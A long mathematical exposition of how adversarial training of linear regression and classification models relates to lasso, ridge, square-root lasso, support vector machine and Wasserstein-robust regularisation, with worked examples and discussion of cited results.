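Adversarial training with ℓ∞ limits on the rows sets some weights to zero, as the Diabetes paths show. Xu and colleagues remark that earlier robust formulations, which limited the rows separately or the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), did not give sparse weights, but this is not true of row limits in general.

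### Any loss norm and any penalty norm

Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove a general version. Let g be a norm that measures the residuals and h a norm that measures the weights. Let the adversary add to X any matrix D for which

g(Dv) ≤ c × h(v) for every vector v.

This condition limits the induced norm of D, the largest factor by which D can turn size in h into size in g. Their theorem states that, for every w and every vector of residuals r,

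max g(r − Dw) = g(r) + c × h(w).

Again, the triangle inequality shows that the left side cannot be larger, since g(r − Dw) ≤ g(r) + g(Dw) ≤ g(r) + c × h(w). To reach the bound, choose a vector v with v·w = h(w) whose size in the dual norm of h is 1. For non-zero r, let

D = −(c/g(r)) r vᵀ.

Multiplying D by w gives −(c × h(w)/g(r)) r, so the perturbed residuals are (1 + c × h(w)/g(r)) r, and their size is g(r) + c × h(w). D stays within the limit because, for any vector z, the size of Dz is c|v·z|, which is at most c × h(z) by the definition of the dual norm. If r is zero, any vector of size 1 can replace r/g(r).

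The matrix D has rank one because its rows are all multiples of the same vector v. The worst case therefore moves every example parallel to v, by an amount proportional to its residual. When g is the ℓ2 norm and h is the ℓ1 norm, the condition on D is equivalent to limiting the ℓ2 norm of each column to c, and the theorem reduces to that of Xu and colleagues.

When both norms are ℓ2, the limit applies to the largest singular value of D. Limiting the Frobenius norm instead gives the same worst case, because a rank-one D attains it and the two norms are equal for rank-one matrices. A Frobenius limit of √n ε is the same as the shared budget for ℓ2 perturbations.

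### When the norm does not separate

The proofs above work because the adversary can lengthen the residual vector without changing its direction. With a per-example radius, the adversary adds ε‖w‖∗ to every absolute residual. Because these additions are equal, they form a vector parallel to the vector of absolute residuals only if the absolute residuals are also equal. Otherwise, for non-zero weights, the triangle inequality is strict and the worst case falls below the penalised value.

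Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that, for any closed and bounded set of perturbations D, the worst case is at most g(r) + h̄(w), where the penalty h̄(w) is the largest value of g(Dw) over the set. Equality holds when r = 0. If the set limits each row separately and g is an ℓp norm, equality holds for every r and w only for p = 1 and p = ∞. This excludes the squared loss, which corresponds to p = 2.

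For ℓ∞ adversarial training, their bounds become

RMSE + (ε/√n)‖w‖₁ ≤ √(adversarial loss) ≤ RMSE + ε‖w‖₁.

In the two-example case, this places √7.25 ≈ 2.69 between 2.59 and the shared-budget value, 2.74. Bertsimas and Copenhaver warn that the gap between the bounds can be large when n is large, but the adversarial loss comes near the lower bound only if one residual is much larger than all the others. For small ε, the coefficient of ‖w‖₁ is about ε times the ratio of the mean absolute residual to the RMSE. For normally distributed residuals, this ratio is about 0.8 for any n.

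With row limits, the robust and penalised problems both give w = 0 once the radius or the penalty is large enough, so Bertsimas and Copenhaver's claim that the two problems may share no solution is too strong. A robust solution can still lie off the penalised path. In the two-example data set from the previous section, adversarial training at ε = 0.5 gives the weights (0.6, 0.8), and adding a multiple of ‖w‖₂ to the RMSE never produces these weights.

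### Absolute loss

With the absolute loss, the norm separates even under a per-example radius. The worst perturbation raises each |rᵢ| by ε‖w‖∗, and the average of these raised values is

(1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗.

This identity holds exactly for every w and every data set, and its additive penalty has strength equal to the radius. For the residuals 3 and 1, the mean absolute loss rises from 2 to 2.5. The worst case is also additive if we measure the error by the largest absolute residual, which rises from 3 to 3.5.

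In both cases the triangle inequality is an equality under weaker conditions. For the sum of absolute values, the two vectors only need matching signs in every entry. For the largest absolute value, they only need matching signs at one entry where both reach their largest absolute value. The adversary can always meet these conditions within a per-example radius.

Under the absolute loss, it also doesn't matter how the adversary divides the budget. Each unit of perturbation adds ‖w‖∗ to the loss of whichever example receives it, so only the average size matters. A root-mean-square limit of ε keeps the average size at or below ε, so the worst case is the same as for a per-example radius of ε. Under the squared loss, a perturbation raises the loss more where the residual is already large, so an adversary with a shared budget can raise the average loss more than one with a per-example radius.

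Adversarial training with the absolute loss and ℓ∞ perturbations is thus exactly least absolute deviations regression with an ℓ1 penalty. It differs from lasso, which adds the ℓ1 penalty to least squares. Without the penalty, least absolute deviations regression estimates the median of the target for given inputs, whereas least squares estimates the mean.

### Nearby distributions

The shared budget also has a statistical interpretation, in which the training set is a probability distribution with mass 1/n on each example. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 between this distribution and another is the smallest root mean squared distance that mass can move in turning one into the other. Distributionally robust regression minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training set.

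Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that the worst case for the squared loss and distance ε is again (RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)². Here the adversary may split an example and send its parts to different places, but this does not increase the worst-case loss, because the triangle inequality also holds for root mean squares over split examples.

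Their proof uses duality, replacing the adversary's fixed budget with a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance. If γ is greater than ‖w‖∗², the adversary's best move for example i has size |rᵢ|‖w‖∗/(γ − ‖w‖∗²), which is proportional to the residual. If γ is lower, the adversary always gains by moving farther. The adversary uses exactly the budget ε² when γ = ‖w‖∗² + ‖w‖∗ RMSE/ε, and the formula follows.

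Blanchet and colleagues keep the labels fixed by giving any change of label an infinite cost. If the labels can move too, the norm becomes the dual norm of the longer vector (−w, 1). For ℓ∞ perturbations this is ‖w‖₁ + 1, and the extra constant does not change the optimal weights. For ℓ2 perturbations it is √(‖w‖₂² + 1), which is flat near w = 0 and does change the solution.

The order of the distance also matters. If we limit the mean distance (order 1) rather than the mean squared distance (order 2), the worst-case squared loss is infinite for any non-zero w. The adversary can move a small mass m by a distance ε/m, which uses a mean distance of ε and adds at least ε²‖w‖∗²/m to the loss, and this grows without bound as m shrinks. For this reason, Stefansson and colleagues consider only orders of 2 and above. Order ∞ limits the longest displacement, which brings back the per-example radius.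 *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) also contrasts an average budget with a worst displacement.

Blanchet and colleagues use the distributional view to choose ε. They take the smallest radius for which, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the ball contains a distribution under which the true weights minimise the expected squared loss. For square-root lasso with many features, this leads to

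ε = (π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n,

where 1 − α is the chosen probability, d is the number of features and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The noise level does not appear, and the radius shrinks like √(log d / n), as it does for ℓ∞ adversarial training. Earlier rules required the ball to contain the true distribution itself, and their radius shrank only like n^(−1/d). With ten features, halving such a radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

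On the Diabetes data, with 142 patients for training and 300 for testing, their rule gave a mean squared test error of 0.60. Square-root lasso with a cross-validated penalty gave 0.57, and ordinary least squares gave 1.38. The gap between the rule and cross-validation was about as large as the variation in the results, and the rule needed only one fit.

### Whether adversarial training is lasso

With ℓ∞ perturbations and the squared loss, the exact robust counterpart of lasso is the shared-budget problem, though even there the exact identity is with square-root lasso. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* states that the minimisers of square-root lasso and lasso match for every positive penalty strength, but this fails when square-root lasso fits the data exactly. With the single data point x = 1 and y = 1, |1 − w| + c|w| is minimised at w = 1 for every c below 1, whereas lasso gives a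 weight below 1 at every positive strength.

Such exact fits are common when there are more weights than examples. Let α̂ be the solution of the dual problem from the previous section, and N the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. The same duality argument now gives N ≤ ‖w‖∗ + ‖α̂‖₂‖r‖₂ for every w, and therefore

RMSE + ε‖w‖∗ ≥ εN + RMSE × (1 − ε√n‖α̂‖₂).

The interpolator attains εN, so it is a solution for every ε up to 1/(√n‖α̂‖₂). This threshold is at least as large as the one for adversarial training, 1/(n‖α̂‖∞). In the two-example data set with ℓ2 perturbations, the thresholds are about 0.44 and 0.32. With either method, the interpolator is therefore a solution for a range of positive ε, unlike in lasso and ridge regression with a positive penalty.

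The comparison also helps to explain why the Diabetes paths of lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training nearly coincide. Suppose that the ratio of the mean absolute residual to the RMSE stays constant as w varies near the solution. The adversarial loss is then an increasing function of the RMSE and ‖w‖₁ alone, so at the solution one cannot reduce either without increasing the other. Because both are convex in w, the solution also minimises a weighted sum of the two and, if the residuals are not all zero, solves lasso for some λ. Adversarial training leaves the lasso path only where changing the weights changes the shape of the residual distribution as well as its scale. With ten features and 442 patients, changing the weights can change this shape only slightly. The shape changes a great deal when the model fits some examples exactly and misses others, as in the data set of two examples.

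## Linear classification and the contrast with weight decay

In classification, as in regression, adversarial training puts the dual norm of the weights inside each example's loss. The usual classification losses flatten out once the model is confidently right, so the norm barely affects the loss on those examples but can affect it a lot on others. Weight decay, the neural-network term for an additive penalty on the size of the weights, does not depend on how well the model fits each example. How much this difference matters depends on whether a linear classifier can still separate the two classes after the attack.

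### The worst-case margin loss

A linear classifier with labels y = ±1 predicts the sign of w·x. The margin of an example is m = y(w·x), which is positive if the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. Classification losses are functions ℓ(m) that never increase with the margin, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin as far as possible, which is by ε‖w‖∗. Hence

max ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε = ℓ(m − ε‖w‖∗).

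Ribeiro and colleagues derive this formula from their theorem on general convex losses. Adding an intercept b, which changes the margin to y(w·x + b), makes no difference because the perturbation does not affect b.

Logistic regression uses ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). Take two examples with margins 3 and 0.2, and let ε‖w‖∗ = 0.5.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
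| 3 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.854 | 0.256 |

The attack raises the loss of the uncertain example by more than eight times as much as that of the confident one, whereas an additive penalty λ‖w‖∗ adds the same amount to both.

The adversarial loss is always below the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖∗, unless the weights are zero, because the slope of the logistic loss is less than 1 in magnitude. At margin m the slope is −1/(1 + e^m), which is minus the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. If the margins stay fixed, the adversarial objective therefore rises with ‖w‖∗ at a rate of ε times the average wrong-label probability on the attacked examples. In regression, the mean absolute residual had the same role.

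### Goodfellow's argument that the penalty can fade

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called ℓ∞ adversarial training of logistic regression "somewhat similar" to ℓ1 weight decay. However, adversarial training subtracts the ℓ1 norm from the model's activation, whereas weight decay adds it to the training cost. The adversarial penalty therefore starts to disappear once the model's predictions are confident enough that the loss is nearly flat, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even when every margin is large. They added that this fading is not guaranteed, and that adversarial training makes a model that underfits do so even more.

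Their printed formula mistakenly multiplies the norm term by the label, so for examples with y = −1 the perturbation lowers the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced this error to a label missing from the gradient. The margin formula above has the correct sign for both classes, and the argument about fading still holds.

In the accompanying experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of the images. The fast gradient sign method, which finds the worst-case perturbation of a given radius for a linear model, raised the error to 99% at a radius of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In terms of the formula, 99% of the images had margins smaller than 0.25‖w‖₁. The experiment shows how vulnerable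 a linear model is after ordinary training, but it does not test the fading, because the model was not adversarially trained.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods directly on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 gave good results. With an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%, while smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They attribute this to weight decay overestimating the damage an attacker can do. With several classes, for example, ℓ1 weight decay treats each output as if the attacker could perturb the input separately for it, although a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all classes.

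In logistic regression, a radius of 0.25 pushes the norm down as strongly as a penalty of 0.0025 when the average wrong-label probability under attack is 1%. A maxout network is not a logistic regression, so this only suggests that the two numbers, which differ by a factor of a hundred, are on different scales.

### Galloway's comparison on the same digits

Galloway and colleagues disputed the claim that the penalty fades. They rewrote the margin as ‖w‖₂d, where d is the signed Euclidean distance from the example to the decision boundary, positive on the correct side. Doubling w doesn't move the boundary but makes the loss twice as steep as a function of d, so weight decay controls the scale of the loss. Training against ℓ2 perturbations replaces ‖w‖₂d with ‖w‖₂(d − ε), which shifts every example by ε towards the wrong side without changing the scale.

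If the shift is large, most examples fall where the loss is nearly linear. There the adversarial loss for ℓ∞ perturbations is close to the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁, so it behaves like weight decay of strength ε. Galloway and colleagues report that this happens on the 3-versus-7 task at a radius of 0.25. The model fits badly at first, its weights shrink while the training loss rises, and few non-zero weights are left by the time the examples reach the curved part of the loss. At a radius of 0.5, training fails altogether.

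They also trained the classifier with weight decay. In one variant, which they call expert initialisation, the weights start as the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The table gives test errors without an attack and under the ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25.

| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 decay of 0.05, expert initialisation | 4% | 59% |
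| ℓ2 decay of 3.25, random initialisation | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ1 decay of 3.25, random initialisation | about 4% | 43% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, radius 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Galloway and colleagues emphasise that weight decay reduced the error under attack from 99% to 59%, a large improvement. But the fairer comparison is with adversarial training, in the last row, which does better with about the same loss of ordinary accuracy. An ℓ1 penalty of 32 reduced the error under attack to 25%, though they doubt that such a model is robust in any wider sense.

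Their case for weight decay rests on a different attack, which sets a few pixels to 1 at the positions of the largest and smallest weights. The adversarially trained models soon did no better than chance against it. The undefended model withstood it, and the model with ℓ2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. Duality explains this, since training against ℓ∞ perturbations favours a few large weights, and an attacker who may change only a few pixels gains most when the weights are concentrated. The result therefore reflects the choice of norm more than a difference between adversarial training and weight decay. An ℓ1 penalty, which also favours sparse weights, should have the same weakness.

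*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) includes a related test on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network. Raising the ℓ2 decay from 10^−4 to 10^−1 increased the size of the perturbations needed to fool the network. The test compares only two decay strengths, but it weakens the conclusion that weight decay brings no benefit.

Whether the pull on the norm fades depends on whether some w satisfies m > ε‖w‖∗ on every training example. If one does, the model can scale up w until even the attacked examples have large margins, and the pull vanishes, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. If none does, then for every w at least one attacked example has a margin of zero or less and a wrong-label probability of at least one half. There appears to be no such w for the linear model for 3s and 7s at a radius of 0.25. After adversarial training, the model still misclassifies 29% of the attacked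 test images, so the average wrong-label probability over all attacked test images is at least 0.145 and the pull on the norm is at least 0.036. This is weaker than an ℓ1 penalty of strength 0.25, but it has not vanished.

### When a robust support vector machine is a regularised one

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with a norm penalty and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. The loss is zero for margins above 1 and has slope −1 below. Adversarial training with the hinge loss can be exactly equivalent to adding a norm penalty if the adversary shares a budget across examples and the classes overlap.

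Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, limit the sum of the perturbation sizes, Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. They assume that the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every example right. Under these conditions, for every w and every intercept b,

worst-case total hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖∗.

The right side is an upper bound because moving an example by a distance s lowers its margin by at most s‖w‖∗, and the hinge loss rises no faster than the margin falls. The adversary reaches the bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, which exists for every w and b because the data are not separable. The example's margin is below 1, where the hinge loss rises as fast as the margin falls, so its loss rises by exactly c‖w‖∗.

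The standard support vector machine penalizes the squared norm. Xu and colleagues note that this gives the same solutions as penalizing the norm itself, up to a change of the trade-off parameter, because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the data are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and let w = 3 and c = 0.5. Both margins are 3 and the largest possible drop is 1.5, so the hinge loss stays at zero, while the penalised objective is 1.5. Xu and colleagues point out that some common ways of mapping inputs into a richer feature space make any data set separable, in which case the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

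If each example has its own perturbation radius ε, the worst-case total is Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ε‖w‖∗). For margins of 3 and 0.2 with ε‖w‖∗ = 0.5, perturbation leaves the confident example's hinge loss at 0 and raises the uncertain example's from 0.8 to 1.3. An adversary who could divide the same total budget freely would use all of it on the uncertain example, raising its loss to 1.8, which equals the penalised value 0.8 + 2 × 0.5. The division of the budget matters here, unlike under the absolute loss in regression, because the hinge loss has a flat part.

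Xu and colleagues argue for the shared budget because separate radii allow all the examples to move in the worst direction at once, which is too pessimistic if the disturbance is noise. They also use the identity to explain why support vector machines work on new data. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, pairing each test example with a nearby training example of the same label. If the inputs are bounded, the share of examples that can be paired within any fixed distance approaches 1 as the sample grows. The norm penalty then bounds how much worse the loss can be on the paired test examples.

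### Separable data and the size of the radius

If the data are separable, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers the loss. Adversarial training keeps this property at small radii. Define

γ = max over ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1 of the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ),

which is the greatest distance, in the attack norm, that a separating hyperplane can keep from all training points. If ε < γ, some w still has positive margins after the attack, and scaling it up drives the adversarial loss to zero. If ε > γ, no w does.

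A single example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows both cases. For w > 0 the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−(1−ε)w)), which decreases as w grows if ε < 1 and increases if ε > 1. The optimal weight therefore jumps from infinity to zero as the radius ε passes 1. Weight decay with 0 < λ < 1/2 gives the finite weight log(1/λ − 1), which is about 2.2 for λ = 0.1.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the general version for the exponential loss, e^(−m). Above γ the adversarial problem has a unique finite minimiser, and this also minimises the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖∗ for some positive λ. The exponential loss makes the reason easy to see. The factor e^(ε‖w‖∗) is common to all examples, so the adversarial loss is e^(ε‖w‖∗)L(w), where L is the ordinary average loss. Taking logarithms gives

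log L(w) + ε‖w‖∗.

This adds a norm penalty, with strength equal to the radius, to the logarithm of the loss. Multiplying the optimality condition by L gives the condition for minimizing L(w) + λ‖w‖∗ with λ = εL(ŵ), where ŵ is the solution. The argument does not carry over to the logistic loss, which does not factor this way.

### The direction that gradient descent approaches

Below γ the weights grow without bound, so only their direction, w/‖w‖₂, settles down. On separable data, ordinary gradient descent is known to approach the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, the one whose hyperplane stays farthest from the training points in Euclidean distance. Researchers call such a preference, which the objective does not contain, the implicit bias of the algorithm. Li and colleagues show that under adversarial training the direction approaches the solution of

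maximise minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ over ‖w‖₂ = 1.

This is the largest ℓ2 margin on the attacked data. For ℓ2 attacks, the subtracted term equals ε for every unit vector, so the best direction is the same as without an attack. For other attack norms, the term varies with the direction, so the limit depends on the radius ε. When ε is near zero, the limit is close to the ordinary maximum-margin direction, and as ε approaches γ, it tends to the direction with the largest margin in the attack norm.

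The points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, illustrate the dependence. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses them with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/4. Without an attack, the best direction is about (0.89, 0.45), toward the point nearer the origin. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε up to 1/4 moves that point to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε), and the best direction changes to point toward its new position. The direction is about (0.94, 0.35) at ε = 0.1 and (1, 0) at ε = 1/4. From ε = 1/4 until the radius reaches γ = 1/2, the classifier gives the second feature zero weight, much as lasso would. An ℓ2 attack leaves the direction at (0.89, 0.45) for every radius below the ℓ2 margin of 0.56.

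This qualifies the argument that the penalty fades. As the attacked margins grow, the pull on the norm goes to zero, but so does the pull towards a better fit, because the same slope of the loss multiplies both. Their ratio does not vanish, and it determines the final direction. Li and colleagues show that the limit also solves the problem of minimising ‖w‖₂ plus an explicit penalty η‖w‖∗, subject to all margins being at least 1, for some η that depends on ε. So the dual norm influences which classifier training selects even where no finite minimiser exists.

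*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) gives a condition that can be checked in advance. The data remain separable under attack if the ordinary maximum-margin classifier still classifies every point correctly, which means that ε is below its ℓ2 margin divided by the dual norm of its unit weight vector. For the two points, this guarantees separability up to a radius of about 0.42, while the true limit is 0.5.

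### Speed and large steps

Adversarial training can converge faster than ordinary training even when both reach the same maximum-margin direction. Li and colleagues prove that for ℓ2 attacks the error in direction after T steps is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary gradient descent. The result requires an attack radius that approaches the ℓ2 margin as T grows, so one must know the margin beforehand. At a fixed radius, their bounds give only a logarithmic rate, with a smaller constant. In their experiment on four points in the plane, the radius was 95% of the margin, and adversarial training lowered even the loss on unattacked data much faster than ordinary training. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) similarly shows that adversarial training with gradient steps reaches a large margin in polynomially many iterations,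 whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the proof by Li and colleagues needs step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features, far smaller than those used in practice. Feng and Paudice prove that, with the logistic loss, gradient descent approaches the same robust maximum-margin direction for any constant step size. After t steps, its distance from that direction is at most of order log log t / log t, which improves on the earlier 1/√(log t). On the two points above, the distance divided by log log t / log t tends to 1, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

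The rate log log t / log t shrinks slowly, from about 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion, while the robust and ordinary directions for the two points are 0.46 apart. A theorem about the limit may therefore only roughly describe a model trained for a realistic number of steps.

Feng and Paudice also found that large steps, which can speed up ordinary training, can slow adversarial training. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data with a large constant step size, the loss fluctuates at first and then falls steadily. Choosing the step size according to the number of steps T brings the loss down to order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. For adversarial training, they construct a separable data set for each ℓ∞ radius below 2 and each large enough T. Whatever the step size, the loss on that data set after T steps stays above a constant that depends only on the radius.

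The data set is a single example with one feature equal to 2 and very many features smaller than the radius. The best classifier ignores the small features, but the ℓ1 norm has a kink at zero, so each gradient step overshoots and the small weights oscillate around zero. Their combined effect can outweigh the progress on the large feature, and the loss rises again infinitely often. The construction uses 16T⁴ small features, or 1.6 billion for T = 100, so it is a worst case that may not resemble ordinary data sets. For any fixed separable data set with ε below γ, the loss falls roughly like 1/t.

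## Gaussian data and the effective ridge parameter

With Gaussian data, changing the weights of a linear model changes the scale of the residual distribution but not its shape. Adversarial training under ℓ2 perturbations with unlimited Gaussian data therefore gives exactly a ridge solution. Its penalty strength, the effective ridge parameter, depends on the perturbation radius, the noise, the true weights and the covariance of the inputs.

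### The population objective

Let the inputs x be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Let y = w\*·x + e, where w\* is the true weight vector and e is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The population objective replaces the average over training examples with an expectation over this distribution, and describes adversarial training when n is much larger than the number of features.

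The residual of a weight vector w is r = (w\* − w)·x + e. This is a sum of Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

s² = (w − w\*)ᵀΣ(w − w\*) + σ².

The mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times its standard deviation s. Expanding the square in the expected worst-case loss, E(|r| + ε‖w‖)², therefore gives

s² + 2√(2/π) ε s‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The cross term is now a product of two simple quantities, the residual standard deviation and the length of w.

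To find the minimum, note that s² has gradient 2Σ(w − w\*), s has gradient Σ(w − w\*)/s, and ‖w‖ has gradient w/‖w‖. Write q = ‖w‖/s. Half the gradient of the objective is zero when

A Σ(w − w\*) + B w = 0,

with A = 1 + √(2/π) εq and B = ε² + √(2/π) ε/q.

Ridge regression on the same distribution minimises s² + λ‖w‖², and its condition is Σ(w − w\*) + λw = 0. The two conditions agree when λ = B/A, so the adversarially trained weights are

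w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw\*, with λ = B/A.

This equation must be solved self-consistently, because λ depends on q, which depends on w, which depends on λ. In practice one guesses λ, computes w, s and q, updates λ and repeats. The objective is convex, so any weights that satisfy the equation are a global minimum.

B is the matching strength from the finite-sample analysis, which assumed that sign(r)x averages to zero over the data, where r is the residual. With Gaussian inputs, the expected value of sign(r)x is √(2/π) Σ(w\* − w)/s, and the factor A accounts for it.

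### Two features with unequal variance

Take two independent features with variances 1 and 0.01, true weights (1, 1), noise variance 0.25 and radius 0.1. Starting from λ = 0.045, the ridge formula gives the weights 1/1.045 ≈ 0.957 and 0.01/0.055 ≈ 0.182. Their length is 0.974. The residual variance is

0.25 + 0.043² + 0.01 × 0.818² ≈ 0.2585,

so s ≈ 0.508 and q ≈ 1.92. Then A ≈ 1.153, B ≈ 0.0517 and B/A ≈ 0.0448, which is nearly the initial guess. One more round leaves λ at 0.0448 and the weights at about (0.96, 0.18).

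The second weight shrinks by more than 80% and the first by only 4%. In general, ridge regression multiplies the weight along a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ). The attack radius is 0.1 in every direction, which is one standard deviation of the second feature but only a tenth of a standard deviation of the first. Weight on the second feature therefore adds little accuracy but makes the model as vulnerable to the attack as the same weight on the first.

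Most of the shrinkage comes from the cross term. A ridge penalty of ε² = 0.01 alone would give weights of (0.99, 0.50). The true weights have a mean squared error of 0.25 without an attack and 0.383 under attack, compared with 0.259 and 0.347 for the adversarially trained weights.

| Radius ε | Effective ridge parameter | Weights | Mean squared error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0032 | (1.00, 0.76) | 0.251 |
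| 0.1 | 0.045 | (0.96, 0.18) | 0.259 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | (0.85, 0.05) | 0.280 |
| 1 | 5.0 | (0.17, 0.002) | 0.95 |

For small radii the effective ridge parameter is close to √(2/π) εσ/‖w\*‖, so it grows linearly with the radius and with the noise. At ε = 0.01, the linear formula gives 0.0028. At larger radii ‖w‖ falls, which raises λ further. All weights reach zero at

ε = √(π/2) ‖Σw\*‖ / √(w\*ᵀΣw\* + σ²),

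which is about 1.12 here. This is the zero threshold for finite samples with expectations in place of sums.

Label noise matters a great deal in this example. If σ = 0, the objective has a kink at the true weights, where s = 0, and adversarial training returns w\* exactly up to the radius

ε = √(2/π) ‖w\*‖ / √(w\*ᵀΣ⁻¹w\*).

Here that is about 0.112, so at ε = 0.1 the weights would be (1, 1) without noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, the second weight is 0.18. With any noise, s cannot reach zero, so λ is positive at every positive radius.

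Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives both thresholds for the case without noise. If every feature has variance 1, they are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 whatever the true weights, and between them

λ = (ε² − √(2/π) ε) / (1 − √(2/π) ε).

At ε = 1 this gives λ = 1, which halves every weight.

### What depends on the Gaussian assumption

The ridge form needs the mean absolute residual to depend on w only through s. Gaussian data guarantee this for every w. The attack norm matters less, because under any other norm the same objective holds with ‖w‖∗ in place of ‖w‖. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Gaussian data therefore give a lasso solution, with

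λ = 2(√(2/π) εs + ε²‖w‖₁)/A,

where A now uses q = ‖w‖₁/s.

A symmetric input distribution does not guarantee that adversarial training is equivalent to ridge regression. Let x take the values ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 0.6) with equal probability, with noiseless targets ±0.6 and ±0.98. Negating an input also negates its target, so the absolute residuals are the same as in the two-example data set from the analysis of regression with per-example perturbations. At ε = 0.5, the adversarial training solution is again (0.6, 0.8), which no ridge penalty produces.

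When the noise is much larger than the model's own error, however, the ridge form holds approximately for any input distribution with finite variance. Suppose the noise is independent of x and symmetric, with a smooth density whose value at zero is f₀. Shifting the noise by a small amount t raises its mean absolute value by about f₀t². The shift is (w − w\*)·x, so the mean absolute residual is about E|e| + f₀(w − w\*)ᵀΣ(w − w\*), which again depends on w only through s. In the two-feature example, the model's own error contributes only 0.0085 to a residual variance of 0.2585, so replacing the Gaussian inputs with others of the same covariance would change the answer only slightly, unless the inputs had very heavy tails.

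The formula also assumes plentiful data. When there are more features than examples, an adversarially trained model fits noisy targets exactly over a range of radii, which does not happen under the population objective.

### Stochastic gradient descent with a moving ridge penalty

A and B also describe how the weights move during training. Sabelli studies stochastic gradient descent in which each step updates the weights using one new Gaussian example and its exact worst-case perturbation. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features d, and the learning rate γ is divided by d. As d grows, the loss and the norm of the weights approach deterministic curves given by a system of differential equations.

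For least squares under ℓ2 attack, the average update at weights w is

−γA × (ordinary gradient + (B/A) w),

with A and B evaluated at the current q. Adversarial training therefore behaves like ridge regression whose learning rate and penalty change as it proceeds. The effective learning rate rises with q and the effective ridge parameter falls with q. In the two-feature example, training that starts at (0.1, 0) has q ≈ 0.1 and an effective ridge parameter of about 0.83, which falls to 0.045 as the model fits better. The large initial penalty has a limited effect because it multiplies small weights.

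Adversarial training and ridge regression with the same schedules have the same average update, but the noise in their updates differs slightly. The size of an adversarial training step depends on the worst-case residual, whose mean square is s² + 2√(2/π) εs‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖². Each ridge regression step multiplies the ordinary residual by A, and the mean square of the product, A²s², is the same except that its last term is (2/π)ε²‖w‖². Sabelli proves that over a fixed training time, the differences in loss and squared norm are at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π), provided that the loss and the norm stay within positive bounds. In simulations, the curves for the two methods nearly coincide.

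If q converges, the weight along each principal direction of the inputs converges to its ridge value, with the effective ridge parameter evaluated at the limit of q. This is the ridge parameter of the adversarial minimum only when the learning rate tends to zero. At a positive learning rate, the fluctuations of individual weights become negligible as d grows, but together they still add to the loss and the squared norm, which changes q and therefore the penalty. The same radius can therefore produce different amounts of shrinkage at different learning rates.

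Sabelli proves that q stays between positive bounds but shows convergence only in simulations. The equation for the limit omits label noise. This equation has a unique admissible solution if ε² is at most the smallest non-zero variance divided by about 8.35 × 10⁻⁵. The condition is mild because, with a smallest variance of 0.01, the radius ε can be as large as about 11.

Adversarial training needs a more carefully chosen learning rate than ordinary least squares. Without label noise, an ordinary least-squares model has zero residuals at the optimum, so the updates vanish there, and any constant γ below 2 divided by the average feature variance moves the weights steadily closer to w\*. Under attack, every worst-case residual is at least ε‖w‖, so updates on single examples keep pushing the weights away from the minimum. The largest learning rate that reduces the distance to the minimum shrinks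 to zero as the weights approach it, so no constant learning rate guarantees that the distance falls at every stage.

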